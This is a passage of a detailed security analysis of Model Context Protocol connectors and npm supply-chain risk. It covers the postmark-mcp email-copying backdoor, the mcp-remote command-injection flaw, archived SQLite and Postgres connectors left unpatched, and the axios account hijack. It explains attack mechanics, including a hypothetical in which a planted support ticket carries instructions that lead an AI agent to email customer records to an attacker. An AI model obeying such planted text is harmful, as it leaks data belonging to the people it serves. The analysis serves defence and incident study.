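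Growth is just as hard to interpret. The Playwright connector now gets more downloads in a week than it got in a month in the spring. The increase may come from more developers adopting it or from a few large companies adding it to their automated tests.

The kits' download totals are a particularly poor guide to how many people use connectors, because other programs also depend on the kits, including applications that call connectors. In April 2026, ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk* page listed 150 million downloads in a month for the JavaScript kit alone, more than ten times Stein's February total for all matched connectors. The kits' totals also leave out some connector installations. DepScope lists two dependencies for the Playwright connector, neither of which is the kit, and none for Chrome's, so installing either connector doesn't necessarily download the kit.

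### The ratios of coding tools to security tools

In a Security Boulevard post, Krell compares downloads of AI coding tools with those of security tools and gives ratios of 28:1 on npm and 10:1 on PyPI. Krell concludes that security tool adoption lags by an order of magnitude, and later calls the same ratios the gap between "AI adoption and AI security governance".

The post doesn't name the packages on either side, the period or the method, and any of these could change the result a great deal. For example, the coding tools might be only Codex and Claude Code. Amplifying's figures show 21.6 million combined npm downloads for those two in the latest week of its data, in early June 2026, but nearly 140 million in the week of the Codex burst. Using the burst week instead would multiply the ratio by more than six, with no change in what developers did.

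The two kinds of tool also reach users in different ways. Krell recommends GitHub's secret scanning, which checks code on GitHub's servers and needs no npm package. Editor extensions and commercial monitoring software don't show up in npm's counts either. Some coding tools, such as Cursor's editor, are missing for the same reason, so the npm ratio could be too high or too low. The large difference between the npm and PyPI ratios suggests that the ratios depend heavily on which tools ship through each registry.

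Ten developers may each install a coding assistant while one scanner on the build server checks everything they produce. That team would have no gap in coverage despite a 10:1 ratio of assistant to scanner installations, so 1:1 would be the wrong target even with perfect data.

The ratios show at most that, among the packages Krell selected, coding tools had far more downloads than security tools. Security practice may well lag behind AI use, but showing that would require a different measurement, such as the share of projects with AI-written code that also run a scanner on every change.

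### Why downloads are weak evidence of trust

A download shows that a person or machine fetched the code, but not that anyone examined it. Because npx fetches and runs code in one step, users have no natural pause in which to examine it. A connector can have a million users and still be unchecked if each of them assumes that somebody else has checked it.

PyPI doesn't display download counts on its project pages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* gives as one reason that a high or low count doesn't necessarily mean a project is good or bad.

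Scoring sites nonetheless count popularity towards safety. DepScope labels the Playwright connector "safe to use" with 95 points out of 100, 17 of them for popularity. Popularity is a reasonable basis for guessing which projects will survive, but it is little evidence that the next release will be safe. A malicious release keeps the popularity points that earlier versions earned, whether it comes from an account thief or from a publisher who turns dishonest, as happened with the email connector postmark-mcp.

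Downloads are more useful for telling a real package from an imitation. Among several connectors with nearly identical names, a user is more likely to have meant to install the one with millions of downloads. *SpellBound* applies this idea by flagging little-used packages whose names closely resemble those of popular ones. The method works less well for new connectors, because the genuine package may have as few downloads as its imitators, and an impostor can buy or script more.

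## postmark-mcp: a publisher who added a backdoor

Postmark, part of the software company ActiveCampaign, delivers emails such as receipts and password resets for other companies' software. In 2025 it released an experimental connector that lets an AI assistant send email through a Postmark account. Postmark's *Teaching AI to speak email with our new MCP server* told users to copy the code from GitHub. The company did not put the connector on npm, so the name "postmark-mcp" was free there, and in September 2025 someone else took it. Their package worked normally at first, then began sending copies of users' emails to an outside address.

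### Two days of normal releases

An npm account called "phanpak", which had 31 other packages, published version 1.0.0 of postmark-mcp on September 15, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). The code was a copy of Postmark's and offered the same four tools. More versions followed within hours. On September 17, version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied outgoing emails to an extra address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, also gives 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The last version, 1.0.18, appeared the same day. The security company Koi published its discovery on September 25, and by then the package had disappeared from npm.

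Postmark says in its statement that the publisher "built trust over 15 versions". Koi describes tools that behave well for months before they turn malicious, and an assistant that copies emails "for months". By Snyk's dates, the package behaved normally for at most two days and copied emails for about eight before it was removed. Scan pages from ReversingLabs, another security company, support the shorter timeline. *postmark-mcp v1.0.9* gives that version's age as 14 days and *postmark-mcp v1.0.18* gives 12 days, and the pages were apparently saved at the same time. A publisher can release fifteen versions in a weekend, so the release dates are more informative than the version number.

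Koi also overstates the backdoor's reach when it says that "every email" was copied. In the code that Snyk printed, the extra address appears in the tool that sends a plain email but not in the one that fills in a saved template. The backdoor also affected only messages sent through the connector. A company's own software normally contacts Postmark directly, so its automatic password-reset emails would not have passed through this code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports that the added line could reset passwords and open all of a user's emails. The printed code does neither, and the connector had no tool for reading a mailbox.

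### Why the usual checks missed it

Many defenses against malicious packages look for a stolen account, an install script or obfuscated code. Nobody has reported that phanpak's account was stolen. The package's metadata, as Snyk reproduces it, contains no install script. That metadata is numbered 1.0.14, so it may come from an earlier release, but Snyk found no notable change besides the added line between 1.0.15 and 1.0.18. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) notes that the package contained no obfuscated code and did not steal passwords or keys. The connector held the user's Postmark key, but the printed code sends that key only to Postmark.

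The package also sent email as expected. When the model called the sending tool, the email arrived and the connector returned a success message that listed the recipient and subject but not the blind copy, so the model had no sign of it. Approving every tool call would not have protected a careful user. The host could show the user the recipient, subject and text supplied by the model, but the connector added the extra address afterwards. The tool's description and list of inputs did not include a field for that address. Snyk recommends its own scanner, MCP-Scan, which looks for hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but concedes that this attack was a backdoor in ordinary code.

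Watching the network would not have helped much either, because the connector passed the extra address to Postmark with the rest of the email, and Postmark's servers delivered the copy. From the user's laptop, the traffic looked like any other email sent through Postmark. Postmark's advice to search the email logs, where the address should appear, was more useful than Snyk's advice to block traffic to the publisher's domain, giftshop.club.

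Koi says its automated "risk engine" caught the change as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it, and that no traditional security tool would have done so. Koi sells that engine, and it published its findings eight days after the release. Anyone could have found the line without special software by comparing the npm package with Postmark's GitHub code. Few users make such comparisons, and on the day of the disclosure it was briefly impossible to do so. Snyk wrote in an earlier version of its post that Postmark's repository had disappeared from GitHub within the past hour, and its analysts could not yet tell whether Postmark was involved. Postmark then denied any connection with the package.

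The package had some weak warning signs. ReversingLabs found that it had one contributor, no declared source repository and no other packages that depended on it. The author field named Jabal Torres, the Postmark employee who wrote the original, but the publishing account was phanpak. Publishers fill in the author field themselves, and the name was probably copied along with the code. These signs would not have singled out the package, because many legitimate connectors are also new, have one author and link to no repository.

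### What pinning would have done

A user who added the package on September 16 with an npx entry that didn't specify a version would have received the backdoor at the first launch after the release of 1.0.16. The connector would have kept working as before.

If the same user had pinned the version they first installed, they would have kept a clean copy. But someone who arrived on September 20 and pinned the newest version, 1.0.18, would have kept the backdoor. The malicious versions were the newest for about eight of the package's ten days, so if new users arrived at a steady rate and pinned the newest version, roughly four in five would have pinned a malicious one. A lockfile has the same limit, since its checksum confirms only that the file is the one the publisher released. Waiting would have worked better here, because a user who refused any package less than two weeks old would never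 have installed this one.

Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from users' machines. Koi's conclusion that every installation was still compromised is probably an overstatement. A connector already running would have kept running, and a copy installed in its own folder would still have worked. A connector configured to start through npx would probably have failed at the next launch, because npm could no longer look up the name.

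### How many emails

Koi estimates that the backdoor copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It starts from 1,500 weekly downloads and supposes that "maybe 20%" were in active use, which it counts as 300 organizations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the totals follow:

1,500 × 0.20 × 10 = 3,000

1,500 × 0.20 × 50 = 15,000

Koi calls this guesswork. Only the download figure was measured, and The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) instead reports 1,643 downloads in total. The two figures are compatible if Koi read npm's weekly counter once, since the package existed for only ten days, but the total contradicts Koi's phrase "1,500 times every single week". Infosecurity Magazine's figure of 15,000 users must be a mistake, because 20% of that would be 3,000 organizations, not 300.

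A count of 1,500 downloads is weak evidence that 300 organizations used the package. According to npm, dozens of mirrors copy each new version as soon as it appears. This package had up to 19 versions in three days, so 1,643 downloads come to about 86 per version. Mirrors and security scanners could account for most of those downloads, perhaps nearly all. An npx user who restarted the host often during those three days would also have been counted several times.

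npm's deletion rules offer another clue. Koi says that the publisher deleted the package after Koi made contact. Under a policy that npm (2020) introduced, the owner of a package more than 72 hours old can delete it only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, has a single maintainer and no other package depends on it. With 1,500 downloads in the week before September 25, phanpak could not have deleted it in the ordinary way. Perhaps npm removed the package, since Koi had also reported it there. Or perhaps the publisher did delete it, and downloads had fallen below 300 once the new versions stopped on September 17. In that case more than 1,300 of the 1,643 downloads came in the first few days, which would fit automated copying much better than steady use by 300 organizations.

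The estimate is proportional to each of its assumptions, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold. The first row below is Koi's, and the others are illustrations.

| Downloads that were real installations | Share in active use | Emails a day from each | Copied emails a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 20% | 10 to 50 | 3,000 to 15,000 |
| 150 | 20% | 10 to 50 | 300 to 1,500 |
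| 150 | 20% | 1 to 5 | 30 to 150 |

The lower rows are at least as plausible as Koi's. Dave Ferguson of ReversingLabs noted that the genuine project had only two stars on GitHub, which suggests that few people would have used a copy of it. The number of emails per user is also uncertain, because people trying out an experimental connector may send a few test messages and then stop. Postmark could probably find out how many emails were copied by searching its records for the extra address, but its statement gives no count, and neither Postmark nor Koi names a confirmed victim. Even one victim could have lost something valuable if an assistant had emailed a contract or a password.

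### Who published it, and why

Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Semgrep says only that the profile linked to the npm account "seems to be" a genuine developer's. The address that received the copies began with "phan", like the account name, and its domain showed a shop for Paris-themed gifts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Koi thinks the shop may be another of the developer's projects.

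All this suggests that the account's owner, not a thief, added the backdoor. The account had also created the package only two days earlier, so a thief would have had little reputation to exploit in postmark-mcp itself. Still, nobody has publicly confirmed who made the change. Koi and Infosecurity Magazine contacted the publisher and got no answer.

The motive is unknown. Koi speculates about money trouble, a bribe or a passing impulse, without evidence for any of them. Ferguson suggests that the attack may have been a test, given how few people used the genuine project. The publisher could also have made an innocent mistake, by copying test emails to their own address and forgetting to remove the line before publishing. The address resembled the publisher's account name, which someone planning a theft had good reason to avoid. The publisher's silence counts against a mistake but doesn't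 rule it out.

### When the owner is the danger

Researchers separate this risk from account takeover. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to connectors, lists stolen maintainer accounts and backdoored updates to legitimate connectors as separate examples of supply-chain compromise. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), Errico, Ngiam and Sojan call it a "rugpull" when a supplier attacks by changing a connector after people have come to trust it. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) describes how the event-stream attacker of 2018 got publishing rights by offering to help with a neglected package, in order to steal from users of Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet. The publisher of postmark-mcp already had publishing rights, having created the package.

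The two risks need different defenses. Two-factor login and short-lived publishing credentials keep other people out of an account, but phanpak was already authorized to publish. Semgrep makes the same objection to the login and token reforms that GitHub, which owns npm, announced that September. The takeover calculation for single-maintainer packages doesn't apply here either, because it covers only theft.

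Requiring a second maintainer's approval works in a company or an established project, where the two people answer to someone else. It offers little protection when a stranger starts the package, because the stranger chooses the second maintainer and could fill that role with another account of their own.

Postmark could have prevented this imitation by claiming the npm name first. Semgrep notes that users of the genuine GitHub version were safe, but installing it meant copying the repository, installing its dependencies and writing file paths into the host's configuration. The npm copy needed only one short configuration entry, which gave users a reason to prefer it. Other companies have also left such names for others to claim. When Errico and colleagues were writing, Slack had no official connector, yet PyPI offered unofficial packages called "slack-mcp-server" and "slack-mcp-server-v2".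 Nothing suggests that either was malicious.

Postmark has since published its connector on npm as "@activecampaign/postmark-mcp", with its three direct dependencies pinned to exact versions. The scope helps users recognize the official package only if they know that ActiveCampaign owns Postmark. Pkg Stats' *@iflow-mcp/postmark-mcp* shows a copy from another npm account that is also described as the "Official Postmark MCP server", apparently because the description was copied from the original. I found no sign that this copy is malicious, but a newcomer who finds both packages could easily choose the wrong one.

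## mcp-remote and the archived SQLite server: flaws and who repairs them

A package can also endanger its users through an honest mistake, and their safety then depends largely on who repairs the code and how quickly. In summer 2025, security researchers reported flaws in two packages that many people had downloaded or copied: mcp-remote and a connector for SQLite databases. The main author of mcp-remote fixed it promptly, but Anthropic declined to repair the SQLite connector because it had already retired the code.

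### How a login address became a command

Some host applications could start only local connectors, so their users reached remote ones through mcp-remote, which relays the messages. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, that let a hostile remote connector run commands on the user's computer. The flaw has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

When mcp-remote first contacts a remote connector, the connector may reply that the user must log in. mcp-remote then requests the address of the login page and opens it in the user's browser. A hostile connector could return an address containing a hidden command. On Windows, mcp-remote passed the address to PowerShell, a program that runs typed commands, which then ran the hidden command. The security company JFrog was able to run any command this way. On macOS and Linux, the company could start programs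 but had much less control over what they did.

The attack happened while mcp-remote was connecting, before the model had called any tool, so approval prompts gave no protection. It worked only if the user connected to a malicious or hijacked connector, or used an unencrypted connection on a network where the attacker could alter the traffic. JFrog demonstrated the attack on its own machine and reports no real victims.

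The mistake is hard to blame on one program. According to JFrog, the official MCP software kit accepted the address from the remote connector, mcp-remote passed it to a small package called "open", and "open" handed it to PowerShell. If one program had accepted only ordinary web addresses, the steps after it would have been harmless. Pico reports in *MCPwn Is Live. We Scanned the Supply Chains of 14 MCP Servers* that "open" had a single maintainer and 92 million weekly downloads in April 2026.

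### One maintainer's repair

JFrog thanks Glen Maddern, the primary maintainer of mcp-remote, for a prompt fix, but doesn't say when it reported the flaw or when Maddern released the fixed version, 0.1.16. According to GCVE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), JFrog reserved the flaw's catalogue number on June 23 and published the vulnerability record on July 9, the day it disclosed the flaw. If JFrog told Maddern around when it reserved the number, the fix took at most about 16 days.

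That speed mattered to larger organizations. JFrog found mcp-remote in Cloudflare's official documentation, in an integration guide from the login company Auth0, and on Hugging Face's blog.

The repair may also have added a dependency to mcp-remote. Pico found that mcp-remote relies on "strict-url-sanitise", a package for cleaning web addresses that has one maintainer and was less than a year old in April 2026. The package's age and purpose suggest that it dates from the fix, though Pico doesn't make that connection.

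GitHub published an advisory on the flaw less than three hours after the vulnerability record appeared and had reviewed it by that evening, according to a copy kept by GCVE (2025). The trade press also covered the flaw, including SC Media in *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients*. npm's audit command uses GitHub's advisories, but it checks a project folder, and a connector started through npx usually doesn't have one.

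Many users probably got the fix without hearing of the flaw. JFrog's sample configuration lists "mcp-remote" without a version number, and with an entry like that npx should have fetched version 0.1.16 at the next launch. Anyone who had pinned an older version stayed exposed until they edited the entry, although pinning would have protected early users of postmark-mcp. Pinning is safest when someone also watches for advisories about the pinned version.

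Nobody knows how many people were at risk. When the flaw became public, total downloads stood at more than 437,000 according to BeyondMachines, a security news site, and 558,000 according to Pico. Both totals include repeat downloads by the same machines, and only people who reached a hostile connector could have been harmed.

### The SQLite connector and its 5,000 copies

When Anthropic introduced MCP, it also published reference connectors that showed developers how the protocol works. On May 29, 2025, it archived most of them, leaving the code public but unmaintained. The archive's notice, which the directory Glama reproduces, says that the code has no security guarantees, will get no further fixes, and is to be used at one's own risk.

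Less than two weeks later, on June 11, Trend Micro privately reported a flaw in the archived SQLite connector. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes it as a SQL injection, in which an attacker slips a database command into text that a program treats as ordinary data. Anthropic replied that the report was "out of scope" because the code was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch.

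Trend Micro illustrates the danger with a hypothetical support desk. A customer submits a ticket whose text contains a database command. The command creates a second ticket, already marked as open, with instructions for an AI agent. When the agent processes the open tickets, it follows those instructions and emails customer records to the attacker. The example is plausible, but the attack works only if the agent treats stored text as instructions, has access to email, and sends the message without anyone's approval.

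How much of this the connector causes is debatable, because its query tool is meant to run complete database commands from the model. Trend Micro's quick patch blocks requests that contain several commands and lets developers pass data separately from the command, which is safer. But the model can still submit a harmful command, and a planted instruction might cause it to. Limiting what the agent may do with the database and with email would address that part of the problem better than a patch.

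The SQLite connector shared a repository with the other reference connectors, as the build record on PyPI's *A simple SQLite MCP server* page confirms. The more than 5,000 copies of the code that Trend Micro reports are therefore almost certainly copies of the whole collection. Many of their owners may never have run the SQLite connector, which makes Trend Micro's inference that its code is now in thousands of agents less certain.

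GitHub normally requires outsiders to copy a repository before proposing a change, so some copies exist only for that reason. By the start of 2026, the shared repository had 9,072 copies, and 1,530 people had proposed changes to it, according to Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem* page. If each of them made one copy to do so, they account for about a sixth of the total.

### A Postgres fix that never reached npm

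The archived connector for PostgreSQL, another widely used database, is a clearer failure because it was supposed to let a model read a database but never change it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that the connector switched the database to read-only mode and then ran whatever query it received. A query could contain several commands, so the first could end read-only mode and the next could delete every table. The patch makes the database accept one command at a time.

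An independent researcher reported the flaw on November 27, 2024, eight days after the first release. A Datadog engineer found it again and sent Anthropic a patch on April 1, 2025. On April 9, the engineer offered the same patch to Zed Industries, which makes a code editor and maintained its own copy of the connector. Zed released a fixed version that day.

Anthropic fixed the connector's source code on May 29, six months after the first report, and archived the connector the same day. It never published the fix to npm, where version 0.6.2 still has the flaw. Anyone who inspects the archived source before installing from npm will therefore read the fixed code but install the flawed version. Other projects can have the same gap, at least for a while. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package, versions [0,]* (2026) describes an unrelated SQLite connector whose developers had fixed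 the source code but not yet released the fix.

One more release would have taken Anthropic little work, since the corrected code already existed, and it would have reached most npx users automatically. It could have suggested that Anthropic still supported the connector, just as the company was trying to tell people the opposite. But that seems a weak reason to leave a known flaw that can erase a database, since a final release can include both a fix and a retirement notice.

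### What happens to an abandoned package

Archiving the source on GitHub doesn't remove a package from npm or PyPI. Old tutorials still work, and so do the commands that models learned from them. Weekly downloads of the Postgres connector rose from about 21,000 in August 2025, by Datadog's count, to 63,270 by spring 2026, according to Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* page. Automated systems surely account for some of that traffic, but downloads of a retired package should be falling.

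Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, points out that the archive directs people to the maintained collection, which has seven connectors but no replacement for the Postgres server. Pauly sells a rival product but is right about the missing replacement.

A publisher can mark an npm package as deprecated, which attaches a warning without blocking installation. Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* page marks that package as deprecated, and the site's pages for five other official packages do the same, so all six install with a deprecation notice. weiseer (2026), in *I scanned 200 popular MCP server packages. Here is what I found*, is therefore wrong to list the six as "silently abandoned", although none had a link to a source repository or had seen a release for more than a year.

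| Official npm package | Days since last release, late May 2026 | Weekly downloads in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| create-server | 550 | no recent figure |
| server-postgres | 541 | 63,270 (April) |
| server-gdrive | 501 | no recent figure |
| server-github | 416 | 147,460 (June) |
| server-slack | 399 | 49,000 (April) |
| server-puppeteer | 382 | 29,000 (April) |

The ages come from weiseer. The download figures come from Socket for Postgres, DepScope's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-github* page for GitHub, and Pico for the last two.

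Few users are likely to see the warning. npm prints it in the terminal, but a host application runs npx in the background, so the text probably ends up in a log file while the connector starts and works.

Automatic checkers can miss the problem. In spring 2026, DepScope's *mcp-server-sqlite* page listed the flawed SQLite package as "safe to use", with no known vulnerabilities and a full security score. Checkers of this kind look for published advisories, and Anthropic had treated the report of the flaw as out of scope. DepScope does warn against the archived GitHub connector, apparently because it is marked as deprecated on npm. DepScope shows no such mark for the SQLite package, which is on PyPI. The package also has a valid provenance attestation, a signed statement of which repository and build process produced it. The statement is accurate, but it doesn't show whether anyone still repairs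 the code.

The maintainer count is no better as a warning. Ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-github* page listed three accounts with publishing rights in July 2025, and DepScope listed six in June 2026, although the package was unmaintained and nobody had released a version in between.

Zed's copy has the Postgres fix, but others may have the flaw under a different name, so an advisory for the original package wouldn't match them. When AWS (2026) fixed a flaw in its own Postgres connector, it asked people to patch any copies and derived code too, but it could not patch those itself. Archived repositories were also more likely to have security weaknesses in the August 2026 census of the official MCP Registry.

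Finally, someone may offer to take over a package. A user's npx entry stays the same when a package changes owner, and the next release arrives in the usual way, whether it contains overdue repairs or, as with event-stream in 2018, malicious code. None of the archived MCP packages appears to have changed hands like this.

A new maintainer can avoid the problem by publishing under a new name, as Zed did, so that each user has to choose the new package. But most people don't switch, and a year after Zed released its repaired copy, the flawed original was more popular than ever. Keeping the old name brings repairs to everyone but requires them to trust a stranger, so it makes sense only if the old owner vets the successor and announces the change well before the first new release.

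### Who pays for repairs

Employers provide the time to maintain many connectors. Six accounts can publish the official file-system connector, and two of them use Anthropic email addresses. In July 2025 its maintainers released a fix for two flaws that could expose files outside the permitted folders, and they were still publishing new versions in January 2026. But this support ends when the employer loses interest. Anthropic also retired the SQLite and Postgres connectors.

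Independent maintainers can seek donations, grants or help from a foundation. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* reviews these options. Tidelift shares its subscription income among the packages its customers use, and GitHub Sponsors passes on donations. Public bodies such as the Sovereign Tech Agency fund open-source infrastructure. Foundations provide legal and organizational help, but this can't replace a project's engineering work. Earlier research cited in the paper found that donations don't consistently lead to more development.

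The study itself examines which Python packages such support should go to. In February 2026 its researchers collected data on 718,750 PyPI packages and about 2 million dependencies. They gave each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on code changes and discussion in the previous 90 days. The impact of helping a package is then

impact = change in maintenance score × number of packages that rely on it

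where the second number includes indirect dependents and the package itself. Suppose a library scores 4 and 1,000 packages rely on it. Raising its score to 10 has an impact of 6 × 1,000 = 6,000. A library that already scores 10 has nothing to gain, however many packages rely on it.

The researchers simulated raising scores to 10 and, separately, letting them fall to 0. They then ranked packages by their share of the total effect. The top 730 packages, or 0.1% of PyPI, covered 80% of it, and the researchers compared that list with the packages that three existing programs support.

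| Packages supported | Number | Share of possible improvement | Share of possible decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own selection | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Tidelift | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% |
| Ecosyste.ms funds | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% |

The comparison favors the study's selection because the study used the same formula to rank and judge packages, and because the lists differ in length. The Ecosyste.ms funds do well for a list of only 97 packages. A fairer test used PageRank, a standard measure of importance in a network, to pick a second list of 730 packages. That list covered less of the possible improvement than the study's selection (69.7%) but slightly more of the possible decline (84.6%).

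The researchers simulated the changes, so none of this shows that money would raise a package's score. Paying the 730 would also be awkward because only a third link to a donation page, though nearly all list contact details.

A more basic limitation is that the formula counts dependent packages, while people usually run connectors directly instead of building other packages on them. In April 2026, ecosyste.ms listed no packages that depended on the official file-system connector, which had almost 1.8 million downloads that month. The formula would therefore count only the connector itself and give it an impact of at most 10, compared with 6,000 for the library in the example. Funding based on dependencies could strengthen the libraries that connectors use, but connectors themselves would almost never receive it.

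### Individuals and companies compared

Pico treats having few maintainers as a warning sign and writes that every exploited connector in a sample of 14 scored below 55 out of 100. But the average for all 14 was 50, so a score below 55 does little to distinguish the exploited ones. Pico's list of exploited software also includes Flowise, which scored 58 and had ten maintainers. In Krell's count, 71% of connector packages had one maintainer, so many of the flawed ones will too, even if solo projects are no worse than others.

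Companies don't always repair their own connectors either. Akamai (2026), a cloud and security company, examined about 300 official connectors and reported flaws in three that link AI applications to databases. Alibaba decided after eight days not to fix its connector, which gave information about database structure to anyone who could reach it over the network. StarTree added an optional login within two weeks but left an injection flaw in the code. The Apache project repaired its connector in about a month. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes a separate case in which Microsoft rejected a report of a flaw, saying the behavior was intended.

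| Software | Responsible | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote | Mainly one person | Date not public | Fixed release by July 9, 2025 |
| Postgres, original | Anthropic | November 27, 2024 | Source fixed after 183 days, no npm release |
| Postgres, Zed's copy | Zed Industries | April 9, 2025 | Fixed release the same day |
| SQLite | Anthropic | June 11, 2025 | No fix planned |
| Apache Pinot | StarTree | September 30, 2025 | Optional login after 14 days |
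| Alibaba RDS | Alibaba | November 17, 2025 | Declined after 8 days |
| Apache Doris | Apache project | November 27, 2025 | Patch after 33 days |

The table can't show who responds faster on average, because researchers choose which cases to publish and only one row belongs to an individual. Solo projects fail as well. Pico reports that attackers exploited mcp-atlassian, a popular connector with one maintainer, before a patch was available. Still, the best and worst responses here both came from companies, Zed and Alibaba.

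How the maintainer handled the last security report is a better sign of a connector's security than a badge or popularity, and in particular whether the fix reached the registry. TrendAI found 4,982 security issues in 2,259 of 9,695 connectors, and verified connectors averaged nearly as many issues as unverified ones. New connectors have no history of security reports, so a company that depends on one should decide in advance who would patch its copy if the maintainer didn't answer.

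## The axios hijack and SANDWORM_MODE: attacks through other npm packages

Most of the code in an installed connector usually comes from packages that other people publish, so a connector can expose users to attack even if its maintainer answers every security report promptly. On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Fresh installations of several connectors would have downloaded one of them. In February, security companies had described SANDWORM_MODE, a group of look-alike npm packages that installed a malicious connector on developers' machines.

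### How the attacker got into axios

Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to Google's report on the attack, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). Its lead maintainer later published an account of the hijack, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on the oss-security mailing list. About two weeks before the malicious release, someone posing as a company founder invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, and then to a video meeting on Microsoft Teams. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date and installed the supposed update. It was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control the machine, and the attacker used it to get the maintainer's npm login.

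The account had two-factor login, as the maintainer told other developers that morning, but this does little against someone who controls a computer where the owner is already logged in. The project had also set up trusted publishing for its 1.x versions, so its normal releases came from an approved build service with short-lived credentials. But the maintainer's account could still publish directly, and the attacker used it to do so. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) uses npm's records to show that version 1.14.0 came from the build service, while 1.14.1 came from the maintainer's account, which now had a new email address. A tool that compared the two records could have rejected 1.14.1 without reading any code.

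Pico counts axios among the packages with a single maintainer, but the npm records that Datadog published list several. Another maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, could not shut out the hijacked account because that account had higher permissions. The attacker also used the account to delete reports of the hijack from GitHub. DigitalBrainJS then contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions. Having another maintainer probably ended the takeover sooner, since the lead maintainer didn't respond publicly until 04:08 UTC.

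### Three hours on npm

The attacker published version 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4, for users of the older release line, at about 01:00. The maintainer puts the removal at 03:15, Google at 03:20 and Datadog at about 03:40, so the first version was available for roughly three hours.

Axios's own code in 1.14.1 was the same as in 1.14.0. The attacker had added one dependency, "plain-crypto-js", whose name resembles that of crypto-js, a real encryption library. An earlier version of this package had appeared about 18 hours before, probably to give it some history on the registry. Axios never used the package, but npm installed it and ran its install script, which downloaded a trojan for the user's operating system. The script then deleted itself and replaced the package's description file with a clean copy, so anyone who inspected the folder later would find no mention of an install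 script.

Larsen and colleagues describe the trojan as fully functional, able to list files, run commands and start further programs. But Datadog Security Labs found serious bugs in two of its three versions. The Linux version sent a list of files to the attacker and then crashed if it was running in a container or on a typical build server. The Windows version never started its main function, but it arranged to download itself again at each login, so the attacker could have supplied a working copy later. Datadog reports no comparable bug in the macOS version.

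Google attributes the hijack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. Its evidence is that the trojan is a newer version of one the group had used, and that the attacker's servers overlap with the group's earlier infrastructure. The maintainer's account adds some support, because the fake company and staged meeting closely match methods Google had already described for this group.

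Neither technical analysis supports the claim that the axios malware also altered connector settings. Both list the files the malware created or changed, and none is a host application's configuration file. The trojan did send the attacker a listing of the user's ".config" folder, where some hosts keep their settings on Linux, but the listing contained only file names, not the keys inside the files. Because the trojan accepted commands, the attacker could have changed those settings by hand on a particular machine, but neither analysis reports this.

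### Exposed connectors and infected machines

Onyekwere's *What the Axios npm Compromise Means for MCP Server Maintainers* reports a scan of 20 connector packages from the week before the hijack. Two web-search connectors, exa-mcp-server and tavily-mcp, depended on axios directly. Exa's connector specified axios "^1.13.6" and Tavily's specified "^1.6.7". The caret means npm can install the named version or any later one below 2.0.0. npm normally picks the newest version in that range, which for about three hours was the malicious 1.14.1.

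In *The Hidden Blast Radius of the Axios Compromise*, Nassri (2026) found the same exposure in other AI packages. The npm connector mcp-atlassian also depended on axios directly, while firecrawl-mcp received it through another package. The automation program n8n required exactly version 1.13.5 of axios, which was safe, but several of its dependencies accepted a range of versions, so a fresh installation could still have included the malicious one. Nassri stresses that none of these packages was itself compromised and that their developers had followed normal practice. Ranges let several packages share one copy of a library, whereas exact versions would often force npm to install many copies.

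This kind of exposure is much more common than infection. A user of exa-mcp-server was infected only if npm installed its dependencies afresh during those three hours, no lockfile held axios at an older version, and the install script ran. Nassri warns that every npx launch can trigger a fresh look-up of dependencies. That probably overstates the danger to existing users, because npx normally reuses its cached copy of a connector, including the old axios, as long as the connector's own version is current. The people most at risk were installing a connector for the first time or running one on build servers that start with an empty cache. If a connector had 1,000 fresh installations a day, spread evenly, about 125 would fall within a three-hour window.

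Neither Onyekwere nor Nassri identifies anyone who was infected through a connector. The clearest confirmed case instead involves an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1 and had access to the certificate that identifies software as OpenAI's. The company concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when each step ran, but replaced it anyway and told Mac users to update their applications. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data. Nassri also describes a build server where a tool started through npx installed the malicious axios and then contacted the attacker's server.

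Users may find it hard to tell whether they were infected, because reinstalling the same connector now installs a clean copy. Onyekwere suggests using npm to search a project for "plain-crypto-js". This works for ordinary projects but would miss a connector started through npx, which keeps its copies in a separate cache. A user who finds the package in either place should assume the attacker had access to the whole machine and replace every password and key on it.

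### The official software kit's dependencies

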